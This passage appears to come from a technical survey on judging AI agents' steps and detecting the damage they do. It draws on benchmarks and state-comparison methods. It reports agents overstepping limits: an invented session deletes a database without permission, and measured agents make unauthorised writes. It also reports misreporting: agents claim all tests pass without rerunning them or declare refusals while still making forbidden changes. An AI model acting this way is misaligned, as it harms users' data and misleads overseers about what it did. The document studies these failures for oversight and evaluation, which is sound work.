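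Labelling actions by type lets a program search them for patterns. Hu and colleagues looked for agents that reran the same tests without changing the code in between, restarting the count after each code edit. In one run, the agent repeated a failing test eight times. Taken together, repeating tests, rereading code and rewriting near-identical scripts appeared in 79% to 98% of tasks, depending on the combination of agent and model, and took up 7% to 23% of the cost.

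A similar search could enforce rule B by looking for a commit that follows an edit with no full test run between them, but the 18 labels are too coarse for this. A commit has the same label as a harmless status query, and a test run has the same label whether it covers one test or the full suite. The label for removing things covers only what the agent created, so deleting a user's database would be labelled "other". Hu and colleagues designed the labels to find waste, and finding harm would require different distinctions.

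*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) labels each action by both what the agent did and how the environment responded. Earlier schemes with four or eight types of action recorded only what the agent did. The paper's 13 symbols distinguish a clean edit from one that causes a syntax error, and a passing test run from one that fails or crashes. Fixed text-matching rules assign the symbols without a model. The paper applies these rules to 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 repository tasks.

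One of those tasks needed a one-line fix. Two agents with the same surrounding software took 37 and 36 actions. The first made a single edit, checked it several times and succeeded. The second edited the file repeatedly, caused 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. A reader can see this difference immediately from the symbols, but not from the action counts.

*Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) records similar information for each step: one of seven action types, the accompanying thought, the tool's output, the files touched and a flag for error messages. A program can extract all of this from an ordinary event log. In both schemes, "clean" means only that no error message appeared. The misplaced line edits described in the first section would count as clean because they corrupted files without triggering an error message. Someone still has to judge whether each action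 was right, since the action type records only what kind of action it was.

### Human labels for agent steps

Fan and colleagues asked people to make that decision. They took 50 tasks from each of four existing test collections and had five models attempt every task, which gave 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps. Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

- **+1** if the step is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by calling the right tool, reading its output properly or correcting an earlier mistake.
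- **0** if the step is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable.
- **−1** if the step is wrong or harmful. This includes misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence, breaking a stated policy and repeating a failed action without changing anything.

The neutral label is usually more useful for agents than for written mathematics, where the solver already has all the information in the problem. An agent often has to try things to learn how its environment works, and a scheme with only "right" and "wrong" labels would penalize that exploration.

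Under an error-propagation rule, every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. This stops the agent from earning credit for carefully carrying out a plan based on a false belief.

Each run went to two annotators with computer science degrees and at least a year's experience of language models. They agreed on 89.1% of steps. Since most steps are correct, two people would often agree by chance, so Fan and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa,

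$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Their value of 0.767 implies that chance alone would give about 53%. The annotators therefore closed roughly three quarters of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The propagation rule probably helped, because once two people place the first error on the same step, it settles many of the labels that follow.

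The annotators could also see labels suggested by three language models, which might have swayed them. To test this, a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made the work easier without adding much bias. The five-point drop in agreement means the suggestions may have had some influence, but the annotators did not simply copy them, since the final labels agreed with the three models on only 67% to 72% of steps.

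### How well models reproduce the labels

Fan and colleagues then gave 20 models the complete runs and the same labelling instructions. They scored each model on the share of steps it labelled correctly and the share of runs in which it correctly identified the step with the first error. If a run has no errors, the model succeeds on the second measure by finding none.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error placed correctly |
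|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the published counts imply that a little over 60% of all steps are labelled +1. A program that always answered +1 would therefore score above 60%, and eight of the 20 models scored 60.0% or less. The second column needs a similar comparison. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes that a method for finding the faulty step should earn credit only if it beats rules that always pick the first, middle or last step. This matters for AgentProcessBench because many runs in two of its four sources go wrong at the first step.

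Both of the judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely gave +1 too readily, which is a dangerous bias in a supervisor. They did worst on neutral steps, which they often marked as correct. The difficulty is partly inherent, because whether a search was useful may depend on whether the agent later uses what it found, and a judge can't know that from the search alone.

Desktop software presents the same problem more starkly. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduces CUAStepBench, a collection of 278 tasks in 177 applications with a human verdict on every step. Only about 500 of its roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a judge that approved everything would be 90% accurate. *SeekJudge* therefore reports the F1 score,

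$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of alarms that are real errors and recall $R$ is the share of errors that raise an alarm. In October 2026, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reported the best score in its comparison, 39.9%. Its judge caught 57.2% of the errors, but about seven in ten of its alarms were false.

The models that Fan and colleagues tested date from early 2026 or before. Later models may be better judges, but the newer results on the same data don't show whether they are. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, whose gains the first section reported, trained models of only 4 and 8 billion parameters. *DeltaTTG* reduced the task to deciding whether a step was beneficial or harmful, and found that prompting a model directly gave 50.83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure can't be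 compared with 81.6%, because the task and method differ, but it shows how much a result depends on how the question is posed.

A more serious limit for coding agents is that none of the four sources includes tasks where an agent repairs a code repository. The sources are HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (research questions that need the web and sometimes local files), BFCL (tasks with sets of callable functions) and τ²-Bench (customer service under a written policy). The runs average 8.5 steps, much shorter than long software tasks. On the longest quarter of runs from each source, the models' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy in placing the first error fell by 11 to 22.

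### How far an error should spread

The rule changes surprisingly little when applied to the invented session, assuming that each edit to the parser is sound in itself and that the judge knows the reset deleted the database.

| Step | Judged by itself | With error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the failing test | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Edits the parser | +1 | +1 |
| 3. Runs the full test suite | +1 | +1 |
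| 4. Runs the reset command | −1 | −1 |
| 5. Edits the parser again | +1 | +1 or −1 |
| 6. Commits | −1 | −1 |
| 7. Reports that all tests pass | −1 | −1 |

Only step 5's label can differ, and the record doesn't show which label is right. If the agent was tidying up its first edit, the step is unrelated to the lost database and keeps its +1. If the agent was reacting to an error caused by the loss of the database, the edit addresses a consequence of the agent's own mistake and inherits the −1. To apply the rule, an annotator has to decide what caused the edit, which is harder than deciding whether the edit is correct.

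Steps 6 and 7 would get −1 even without the reset, because the commit breaks rule B and the report makes a claim about untested code. Under propagation, however, the labels alone don't distinguish these new faults from the consequences of an earlier one, so a long series of −1 labels might contain one mistake or several. For oversight, two fields would be better, one for the step's own fault and one naming the earlier step it depends on. Neither scheme records severity, so deleting a database and overstating a test result both get −1.

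Propagation also makes scores depend on when an agent gives up. Of the five models that produced the runs, Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could accumulate many wrong steps. Ranking agents by their share of correct steps would reward stopping early.

To test whether the rule is useful in practice, Fan and colleagues used step labels to choose among eight attempts at each GAIA question. The judge first kept the attempts it predicted would succeed, then used its step labels to pick one. The table shows how often the chosen attempt was correct.

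| Judge | With error propagation | Each step judged independently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that propagation helps when a judge is good enough to recognise a chain of errors. This explanation makes sense, because a judge that misplaces the first error will mark every later step as wrong, but the evidence for it is slight. All the percentages fit a test set of 53 questions. If so, the three differences are two, seven and three questions, and only the difference of seven looks like more than noise.

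### Choosing between two actions

A judge can compare two actions instead of giving each an absolute label. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 test cases of this kind. In each one, the judge receives the history $h_t$ up to step $t$, a description of the available tools and two possible next actions. It must pick the correct action $a_t^+$ over a plausible but incorrect one $a_t^-$. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

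The incorrect actions come from offline and online sampling. In offline sampling, a model receives the history of a known good solution and proposes the next action. If the proposal differs in substance from the real next action, the two form a pair. This isolates a single mistake in an otherwise sound run. In online sampling, an agent attempts the whole task, and when it fails, a language model finds the first wrong step and writes a correction. Smaller problems may already have built up in the history before that step.

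Both methods can produce unfair pairs, since a task may have more than one good solution. Li and colleagues therefore used three strong models to judge whether the supposedly correct action was better. They kept the pairs that all three models approved, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 cases checked by the models, human judgement agreed 96% of the time.

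Of the 17 models tested, many of the open-source language models and the process reward models trained for mathematics or web browsing failed to exceed 55%. This is further evidence that scorers don't transfer well between fields. Training on similar tool-use examples helped considerably, but two reward models trained to imitate correct answers performed 20.4% and 13.6% worse, in relative terms, on kinds of task absent from their training data.

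Comparing two candidate actions avoids several of the difficulties in AgentProcessBench. A judge that tends to approve everything still has to choose one. The judge needs no neutral category, and there is no error to propagate because both candidates share the same history. A comparison can also expose a skipped step. If the candidates at step 6 of the invented session are "commit" and "run the full test suite", the missing check is one of the options. This works only if someone thinks to propose the check, and a later section explains how to label omissions when nobody has.

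The format suits a system that needs the best of several generated actions, but it suits a gate less well because a gate usually has only one action to judge. Preferring the smaller of two proposed deletions also doesn't show that the smaller one is safe, since both may be unacceptable.

### What a step label measures

A −1 is easy to read as a claim that the run would have gone better without that step. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, argue that step labels rarely support this reading. They distinguish three levels of evaluation. The action level concerns what the agent will do next, the task level concerns how uncertain the result is, and the step level concerns whether one particular action changed the result. For the last of these, they define the effect of replacing action $a$ with action $a'$ as

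$$\theta_t(a, a') = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(a') - Y(a) \mid h_t\,\right],$$

where $Y(a)$ is the result of the run if the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$. The history is fixed, and everything after step $t$ can change.

No single record contains this quantity, because the agent took only one of the two actions. He and colleagues estimated effects by replay. They restored a run to the state it had reached after step $t$, let the agent continue several times and averaged the results. Call that average $v_t$. The contribution of the step is then

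$$\Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}.$$

If continuations succeed 90% of the time before a step and 60% of the time after it, the step's contribution is −0.3. Contributions over a whole run add up exactly to the difference between the actual result and the result expected at the start. At some points, the agent takes the same action in every replay, which leaves nothing to compare, so He et al. substituted a different action, executed it and let the agent continue from there.

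The researchers chose a task that is easy to replay. The agent received a description of a software problem and read-only access to a repository, and had to name the files that needed changing. The researchers collected 499 such runs from 12 repositories, using OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, and scored each run by the share of the correct files the agent found. The step-level test used 38 runs, with five points in each run and eight continuations from each point. Including the substituted actions, it took 1,901 replays and 12.7 hours of computing.

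Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which is about what chance would produce. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The results varied from replay to replay, but the variation depended mainly on the agent's task. The step's position and the type of tool explained almost none of it.

He and colleagues present this as a limit on what can be measured at an affordable cost, and don't claim that single steps never matter. Their test could only have detected large effects. With a pass-or-fail result, a step that cut the agent's successes from eight out of eight to four out of eight would not reach the 5% significance threshold in a standard exact test. The task also left little room for harm, because the agent found all the right files in 94% of runs, could not change anything, and could usually recover from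 a poor search by searching again. In half of the segments tested, all eight continuations scored the same. An agent that edits and deletes might take steps with much larger effects, but its runs are also harder to restore and replay.

Compaction is another obstacle to replay, which works only if the record is enough to reconstruct what the agent knew. If compaction replaced part of the context with a summary that nobody stored, restoring the run doesn't restore the agent's situation. None of the 499 runs involved compaction, but in the invented session it happens just before the most harmful step.

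The second part of the argument is that judges tend to pick a later step as decisive when they read the complete run. He and colleagues asked a judge to name the decisive step in 70 runs, first from the opening 60% of the run and then from the whole run with its result. The judge's choice moved later in 59 runs, stayed the same in ten and moved earlier in one. On average it moved by 54% of the run's length. Two other judge models showed the same tendency. He and colleagues suggest this happens because later steps are consequences of the step being judged, so a judge that sees them confuses what the step caused with what followed it.

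The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. A judge that sees only the first 60% of a run can't choose a step from the last 40%, so even a judge that picked steps at random would move later by about 20% of the run's length when given the rest. The judge also saw the result along with the later steps, so the experiment can't separate their effects. And a later choice may be a better one if the decisive step came late. Still, the shift was well beyond 20%, which shows that the choice depends heavily on how much of the run the judge has read.

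In 90.0% of runs in the same data, the judge chose a step that opened or revealed one of the files that needed changing, although such steps made up only 41.3% of the total. It was picking out steps relevant to the answer, which are not necessarily the steps that changed the result. He and colleagues give two examples of the difference. A search that returns nothing adds no content to the record, but it may lead the agent to abandon the right folder. Reading a long file adds thousands of words and may change nothing that the agent does next.

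This criticism also applies to methods that estimate a step's value from completed solutions, such as Math-Shepherd, because later events affect the label. The cases in ToolPRMBench are closest in form to $\theta_t$, since they hold the history fixed and vary one action. In its online cases, however, the model that located the first error had read the whole failed run.

### Which uses survive the objection

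Labels that record a broken rule are unaffected. Step 4 of the invented session deleted data without permission, whether or not the parser ended up working. Replaying the session could not change this label, because it depends only on whether the action broke an instruction. Most of the judgements a supervisor needs from a gate or an audit are of this kind. Under the definitions Fan and colleagues use, −1 covers both these violations and steps that merely lead away from the goal, which is a good reason to record the two separately.

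Action types also remain useful for describing and predicting behaviour. He and colleagues tried to predict which target an agent would choose when it turned to something it hadn't opened before. One of their three guesses was right 32.6% of the time using only the latest tool output, compared with 5.8% using the dependencies between files. Comparing many runs doesn't require assigning blame within a single run either. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, among agents attempting the same task, those that gathered more context before editing and tested more were more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, but it is a reasonable basis for deciding what to examine.

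Using step labels to choose among finished attempts is still justified, because one can check the choices directly against the results. In the GAIA experiment, adding step labels to a judge's overall prediction improved the choice for all five models tested. If the set contained 53 questions, the gains ranged from one to eight questions. The best combination reached 64.2%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 77.4%. For this use, the labels don't need to identify causes, as long as runs with better labels tend to be better runs.

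A judge's choice of decisive step can still help with debugging, since it usually points to relevant material. It shouldn't go into an incident report as the cause of a failure unless someone has confirmed it, for example by restoring the earlier state and trying a different action.

Training is the least settled use of step labels, and a later section examines experiments that turn them into rewards. Even the milder idea of using process grades to choose which successful runs to imitate has not been properly tested. *AgentLens* (2026), which grades repository runs by the quality of their process, proposes this but notes that measuring the benefit would require training the same model separately on quality-selected successes and on an equal number of randomly selected ones.

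## Labelling changes to files, databases and other state

Step 4 of the invented session got a −1 on the assumption that the judge knew the reset had deleted a database. The judge may not be able to tell this from the command alone. For example, `make reset` runs a recipe stored in one of the project's files, and that recipe could clear a cache or delete a database. To label the effect, a judge has to compare the environment before and after the command runs.

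### Observed, required and permitted changes

Think of the environment as a long list of locations, such as files and database rows, each with some content. A change is a location together with its old and new content. Three sets of changes are enough to define damage:

- $D$ contains the observed changes, found by comparing two states.
- $Q$ contains the changes that the task requires.
- $P$ contains all the changes that the user permits, including everything in $Q$.

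Damage and unfinished work are then

$$\text{damage} = D \setminus P, \qquad \text{unfinished work} = Q \setminus D.$$

In the invented session, the user required a repaired parser. Rule B is written on the assumption that the agent will commit, so a commit is permitted even though nobody required one. Rule A protects `config/`, so $P$ contains no changes in that folder. Under Rule C, $P$ includes deleting data only if the user agrees.

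| Change | In $Q$? | In $P$? | In $D$? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parser works again | Yes | Yes | Unknown after step 5 | Possibly unfinished |
| A new commit | No | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Any change in `config/` | No | No | No | Rule A kept |
| The database is gone | No | No | Yes | Damage |

The damage is the lost database. Whether any work is unfinished depends on whether the parser works after the second edit. A file comparison shows only that the parser changed, so someone has to run the tests. The check on `config/` is more conclusive because it would catch a change made by the reset script even if no command mentioned the folder.

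*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same definitions for 47 tasks in simulated office, shopping and finance software. It counts the elements that had to change ($T$), those the agent changed correctly ($M$) and those the agent changed but should have left alone ($M_b$). A run passes only if $M/T = 1$ and $M_b/T = 0$. The rule is strict, but three human volunteers met it on 93.6% of tasks, compared with 55.3% for the best model.

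They count one kind of mistake leniently. If an agent buys the wrong number of shares, the error lowers $M$ but leaves $M_b$ at zero, because the balance and the holding both had to change anyway. Under the definitions above, the purchase is both unfinished work and damage, because the user never permitted that number.

Each of those tasks has one correct final state, but a programmer can fix a parser in many ways. So for coding, $Q$ works better as a condition, such as "the tests pass", and $P$ as a region, such as "anything in the parser file".

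### Obtaining the differences and tracing them to a step

Version control already lists changes to files, but only the files it tracks. Projects usually configure it to ignore local databases, so for the invented session it would probably list the parser edits but not the database change in step 4. A snapshot of the whole disk would include the database.

For databases, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, save every table before and after a run and match rows by their primary key, the field that identifies a row. A key that appears only afterwards is an addition, and one that appears only beforehand is a deletion. The modified rows are

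$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, x') : \mathrm{key}(x) = \mathrm{key}(x'),\; x \neq x'\}.$$

Each of the 224 tasks lists the expected changes and a few fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other change counts as damage and fails the task. This closed-world rule means that task authors don't have to foresee every way an agent could cause harm.

The comparison depends on accurate saved copies. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured the damage that agents do in simulated business databases. The test environment returned at most 100 rows to any query that did not set its own limit, so a copy made without setting one would have missed most of a large table. The environment also deleted the database when a run ended, so Khurdi had to save the final state first. To find out which differences were noise, Khurdi repeated identical actions on five fresh copies, and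 only timestamps varied. Saving 18 tables with 10,633 rows took 0.3 seconds, so time is no obstacle at that scale.

A judge can label a run by comparing its first and last states. To label a step, the judge needs the difference between the states before and after it, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, or some other way to connect a change with a call. Khurdi goes through the calls in order and matches their arguments to the changed rows. This works for a call that names the row it updates, but it would fail for `make reset`, whose arguments don't identify what it changes.

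Taking snapshots between calls avoids having to guess what each call changed. *Planarian* takes snapshots of files and running processes, and doing so after every call added 1% to 3% to the completion time of its test tasks. In the invented session, the database would be in the snapshot before step 4 but not in the one after it.

Some changes are still hard to attribute to a particular action. *Planarian* waits for running calls to finish before it takes a snapshot, so it records one combined difference for calls that ran in parallel. A background process may write a file several steps after the agent started it. In a shared service, a colleague may have made the change, but *Planarian* assumes that nobody else alters the data the agent can see.

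### Authorised writes in office work

Finding $D$ is mostly engineering, while $P$ requires a judgement about what the user meant. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a collection of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks with an explicit list of authorised writes for each. A write is a successful tool call that changes something. If $W(\tau)$ is the sequence of writes in run $\tau$, the collateral damage is

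$$CD(\tau) = \mathrm{set}(W(\tau)) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

$A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the writes that the user asked for. $A_{\text{implicit}}$ is for bookkeeping and contains only one kind of write, marking an email as read when the agent also acts on it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's urgent complaint. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply, which meets the goal, but also commented on a linked internal ticket, which counts as damage.

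Every task combines one of four traps with one of four state structures, which describe what surrounds the item that the user wants changed.

| Trap | Example | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The user wants an email forwarded, and two emails fit the description | 38.8% |
| Overreach | The agent answers a customer and also comments on a ticket | 11.0% |
| Mis-targeting | The agent replies to a similar-looking email | 7.8% |
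| Cascade harm | The agent moves a meeting and sends outside partners new invitations | 6.5% |

| State structure | What surrounds the target | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent | A recurring series, an email thread or a parent ticket | 22.1% |
| Cross-tool | Linked records in other tools | 21.0% |
| Externally reachable | Recipients outside the organisation | 11.0% |
| Independent | Little that is related | 9.4% |

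The 11 models each attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs caused damage.

| Model | Goal met | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% |
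| GLM-5 | 89.0% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |

Success rates here are a poor indicator of how often a model causes damage. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often, but DeepSeek caused damage three times as often.

The paper reports that 12.8% of successful runs caused damage, but this figure depends largely on how the paper scores ambiguous tasks. In these tasks, the agent should ask before it writes anything, so there are no goal conditions and every run counts as successful. Ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 252 successful runs that caused damage. Among successful runs of the other tasks, 60 of 1,477 (4.1%) caused damage. The 4.1% figure is the better measure of how often an agent completes a clear request and also does something it shouldn't.

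SABench's list of authorised writes is deliberately narrow. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing the official labels. They reached a clear majority on 78 and matched the official label on 72 of those. In the other six, they accepted a write that SABench forbids, so SABench seems to err on the strict side. Counting only writes visible outside the organisation halves the damage rate to 7.6%, but the order of the models stays similar.

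When the researchers told three of the models to ask before any external write or any write to an item that the user hadn't named, damage fell by 52% to 71%, but goal completion also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

SABench identifies damage from the tool calls and doesn't search the state for unexpected changes. This works because each simulated tool does only what its name suggests, but the reset command does more. According to the paper, a version for coding agents would need permissions tied to file paths and would have to identify writes by comparing states.

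### Damage that success checks miss

Success checks usually cover only the part of the state named in the goal. To test what these checks miss, Khurdi ran nine models on 20 customer-service and IT tasks, with 8 to 32 attempts at each task. In one task, the user asks the agent to reopen an incident and advance a change request. The change request needs approval from a Change Advisory Board, a committee that signs off on changes to IT systems, but the database contains no approval. The agent should reopen the incident but not advance the change request.

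Three of the models had no contact with the tasks until the main experiment. They produced 20 damaging runs on this task, and the environment's own checks scored 18 of them as successes. The checks test whether the incident is open again and whether the request still has its old status. In those 18 runs, the agent left the status unchanged but edited something else, such as the request's description or implementation plan, or a work note on the incident.

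Khurdi found the same split in all 58 damaging runs of this task in the published data. The checks passed the 21 runs that left the status unchanged and failed the 37 that changed it.

Of the 20 runs counted as damage, only two changed the status of the request, which was the act that needed approval. The other 18 count because the task's list permits very few changes, though an unlisted change such as a stray work note may do no harm. The result is good evidence that a goal check leaves most of the state unexamined, but it doesn't show that those 18 runs did anything serious.

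Khurdi favoured the hypothesis that agents tend to present damage as a refusal. In 12 of 16 runs during development, Llama 3.3 70B had made the forbidden change while declaring that it refused. A judge reading only the transcript would have praised those runs. Before testing the new models, Khurdi wrote down what result would count against the hypothesis, and that result occurred. None of gpt-oss-120b's 12 damaging runs contained a refusal, and only one of DeepSeek V3.2's four did. Khurdi therefore reports the behaviour as a peculiarity of the Llama family. The 12 Llama runs are still a good reason to check the state as well as the transcript.

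The repeated attempts also show how little one clean run proves. If a model causes damage on a task with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent runs all look clean is

$$(1 - p)^k.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 attempts at the approval task, so the chance of damage per attempt, $p$, is about 0.16. At that rate, an auditor who ran one test would have an 84% chance of missing the problem, and one who ran four would miss it about half the time. An auditor would need 18 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

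No model caused damage on every attempt at any task, which gave the paper its title. However, Khurdi designed most of the tasks to cause damage some of the time, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary work. Only five combinations of a new model and a task produced any damage, and Khurdi calculates that the data are consistent with up to 45% of such combinations causing damage every time. The arithmetic of repeated tests applies to any task with an intermediate $p$, however common such tasks are.

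### Looking for side effects that nobody listed

Closed-world lists of permitted changes are practical when the state is a database with known tables. No complete list exists for an agent on the open web, which can sign up for a service, add an item to a basket or accept an extra charge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a separate search for side effects.

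The verifier, a judge built from language models, first writes a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) from the task alone. In earlier versions, one model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. Separating the two steps removed that bias, but a rubric written beforehand covers what the task needs and can't list everything that might go wrong.

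The verifier therefore scores the rubric using the agent's actions and screenshots, then goes over the run again to find unrequested actions with material effects that the rubric hasn't penalised. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, but the agent also put the sensor in the basket. The second pass caught this extra action, which no sensible rubric for a comparison would have mentioned.

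A side effect of this kind almost always makes the verifier mark the outcome as a failure, but it lowers the process score only partly, depending on how serious the side effect is.

On two sets of human-labelled runs, the complete verifier approved only 1% and 8% of those labelled as failures, but it also rejected about a third of those labelled as successes. Rosset and colleagues don't report how much the side-effect pass contributes, so these figures are evidence only for the verifier as a whole. The pass also relies on screenshots and the record of actions, and would have difficulty detecting an effect that neither shows.

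### Severity and reversibility

Khurdi grades each change by severity: low for details that are easy to correct, medium for a corrupted workflow, and high for deletions, external messages and altered contracts. A run gets the grade of its worst change. Where a damaged row contains a price, Khurdi also adds up the money involved.

This scale ignores the number of changes. One run reassigned 189 customer cases it should not have touched and still got the lowest grade, because reassigning a single case is minor. Khurdi acknowledges the problem but had no defensible way to weigh many small changes against one large one. A simple improvement would be to record the grade and the number of changes separately and let readers of the report weigh them.

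Reversibility also needs its own entry. Khurdi distinguishes two ways an action can be irreversible. Some actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone with the available tools. Others bypass an approval. An administrator can restore the old status of a change request, but this doesn't create the authorisation the agent should have had. In the invented session, a backup could restore the database, but the agent would still have broken rule C. A good recovery should lower the severity of step 4 but leave its −1 in place.

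*Planarian* shows what recovery involves when an agent works both on its own machine and on a remote service:

1. The software pauses the agent's isolated environment and saves its files and running processes. It also notes how many remote requests the agent has made so far.
2. Before a request changes a remote database, the software saves the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows the request touched.
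3. To roll back, it reverses the remote requests in the opposite order and then restores the local files and processes.
4. It adds a description of the restored state to the agent's context, which would otherwise describe effects that no longer exist.

Restoring only the local part can make matters worse. If an agent has corrected database records and written a report on the corrections, removing the report leaves corrections that nobody can trace. *Planarian* refuses any remote request that it can't reverse. This keeps the saved states reliable but rules out some useful work. The prototype handles only database requests.

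Common tools offer less. Claude Code saves checkpoints that let a user rewind an agent's changes. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, these include only changes made with Claude Code's file-editing tools, so rewinding can't undo changes that shell commands make to files. In the invented session, a rewind would restore the parser, assuming the agent edited it with those tools, but not the database. *Planarian* could recover the database from a snapshot taken just before step 4, but would lose the edit made at step 5.

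### What a comparison of states can't settle

If an agent copies a file of passwords to an outside server, no local file changes and $D$ is empty, so a judge has to monitor what leaves the machine. SABench marks writes that reach outsiders but doesn't mark reads, so it would miss an agent opening a confidential email without cause. *SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, judges both their actions and the resulting project files. Its simulated network services prevent real leaks during testing but limit what the test can show about downstream effects.

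An agent can also make a change and undo it. For example, it might open a private folder to everyone, let another program copy the contents and then restore the old permissions, so that the first and last states match. Snapshots between calls would reveal the change, unless the agent did everything in one shell line. A record of writes, like the one SABench uses, would include both permission changes if the agent made them through separate tool calls.

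Remote state may be completely inaccessible. For simulated tasks without a real database, *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes using a language model to infer the current state from the agent's tool calls. This is convenient for testing, but it assumes that the effects of the calls can be inferred from the calls themselves. A model that had never seen the contents of the reset script could easily miss what the script did to the database.

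A faithful copy of a service may still omit something important. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant because the agent can't see them, but SABench counts an unrequested invitation to an outside partner as damage.

Finally, two runs can produce the same difference but deserve different labels. If the agent had asked before step 4 and the user had agreed, the database would still be gone, but its deletion wouldn't be damage. In the approval task, advancing the change request is right only with the board's approval. $P$ therefore depends on what people have said and approved by that point in the run, so a judge who has only the two states can't determine it.

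Rule B is even harder for this method. A commit made without a full test run can leave the same files and version control entries as one made after it. The user permitted the commit, so it isn't in $D \setminus P$. Running the tests need not change anything, so a skipped test run isn't in $Q \setminus D$ either.

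## Labelling what the agent failed to do

In the invented session, the agent did not run the tests after its second edit or update the documentation, and it left almost every file in the project unchanged. Only the missing test run is a fault, because rule B required the agent to run the tests and nothing required the rest. Something left undone counts as an omission only if the agent was required to do it, so a judge has to know what was required before it can identify omissions.

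### The parts of a duty

A duty has four parts:

- **The trigger** brings the duty into force. For rule B, it is an edit.
- **The required act** is what the agent must then do, in this case run the full test suite.
- **The deadline** is the point by which the agent must have done it. For rule B, that is the next commit.
- **The evidence** is whatever would show that the agent did it, such as a result from the full suite returned after the edit.

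Suppose the trigger last occurred at step $i$ and the deadline arrives at step $j$. Let $e(k) = 1$ if step $k$ supplies the evidence and $0$ if it doesn't. The agent has omitted the required act if

$$\sum_{k=i+1}^{j-1} e(k) = 0.$$

The last edit in the session is step 5 and the commit is step 6. No steps lie between them, so the sum is zero and the agent has broken rule B. For a duty that the agent can meet at the deadline itself, such as mentioning something in its final report, the sum also includes step $j$.

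The −1 belongs on the commit at step 6, because the failure becomes certain only then. The edit at step 5 was sound, and the agent could still have run the tests after it. A label on the whole run wouldn't show which action broke the rule. Labelling the commit also makes it possible to record the missing step in a scheme that labels only recorded steps. The label should name the duty and the window the judge searched ("no full test run between steps 5 and 6") so that someone else can check it. The commit is also the last point at which a gate could have stopped the violation. A later section describes software that tracks such rules.

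### Evidence that is out of date

The edit at step 5 changed the code and created a new duty to run the tests. The run at step 3, in which every test passed, fulfilled only the duty created by the edit at step 2, because a test result describes only the code that was tested. A judge who just looks for a test run in the record could mistake the one at step 3 for compliance. Even an up-to-date result would have been inadequate if the agent had run only the parser's own test after step 5, because rule B requires the full suite.

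For coding tasks, a program can detect most outdated test results. It computes a fingerprint of the project's files (a short string that changes whenever their contents do) at each test run and again at the commit. If the fingerprint at the commit differs from the one at the last test run, the agent has changed something since the tests.

The report at step 7 is a separate fault. Rule B applies to commits, whereas the duty at step 7 comes from the agent's claim that all tests pass, which requires a result for the project as it now stands. Either fault can occur without the other. If the agent had written "I did not rerun the tests after my last edit", the report would have been accurate, but the commit would still have broken rule B. If the agent had skipped the edit at step 5, the commit would have complied with rule B because the tests at step 3 would have followed the last edit. The claim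 would still have been out of date, since the database disappeared at step 4 and some tests may need it.

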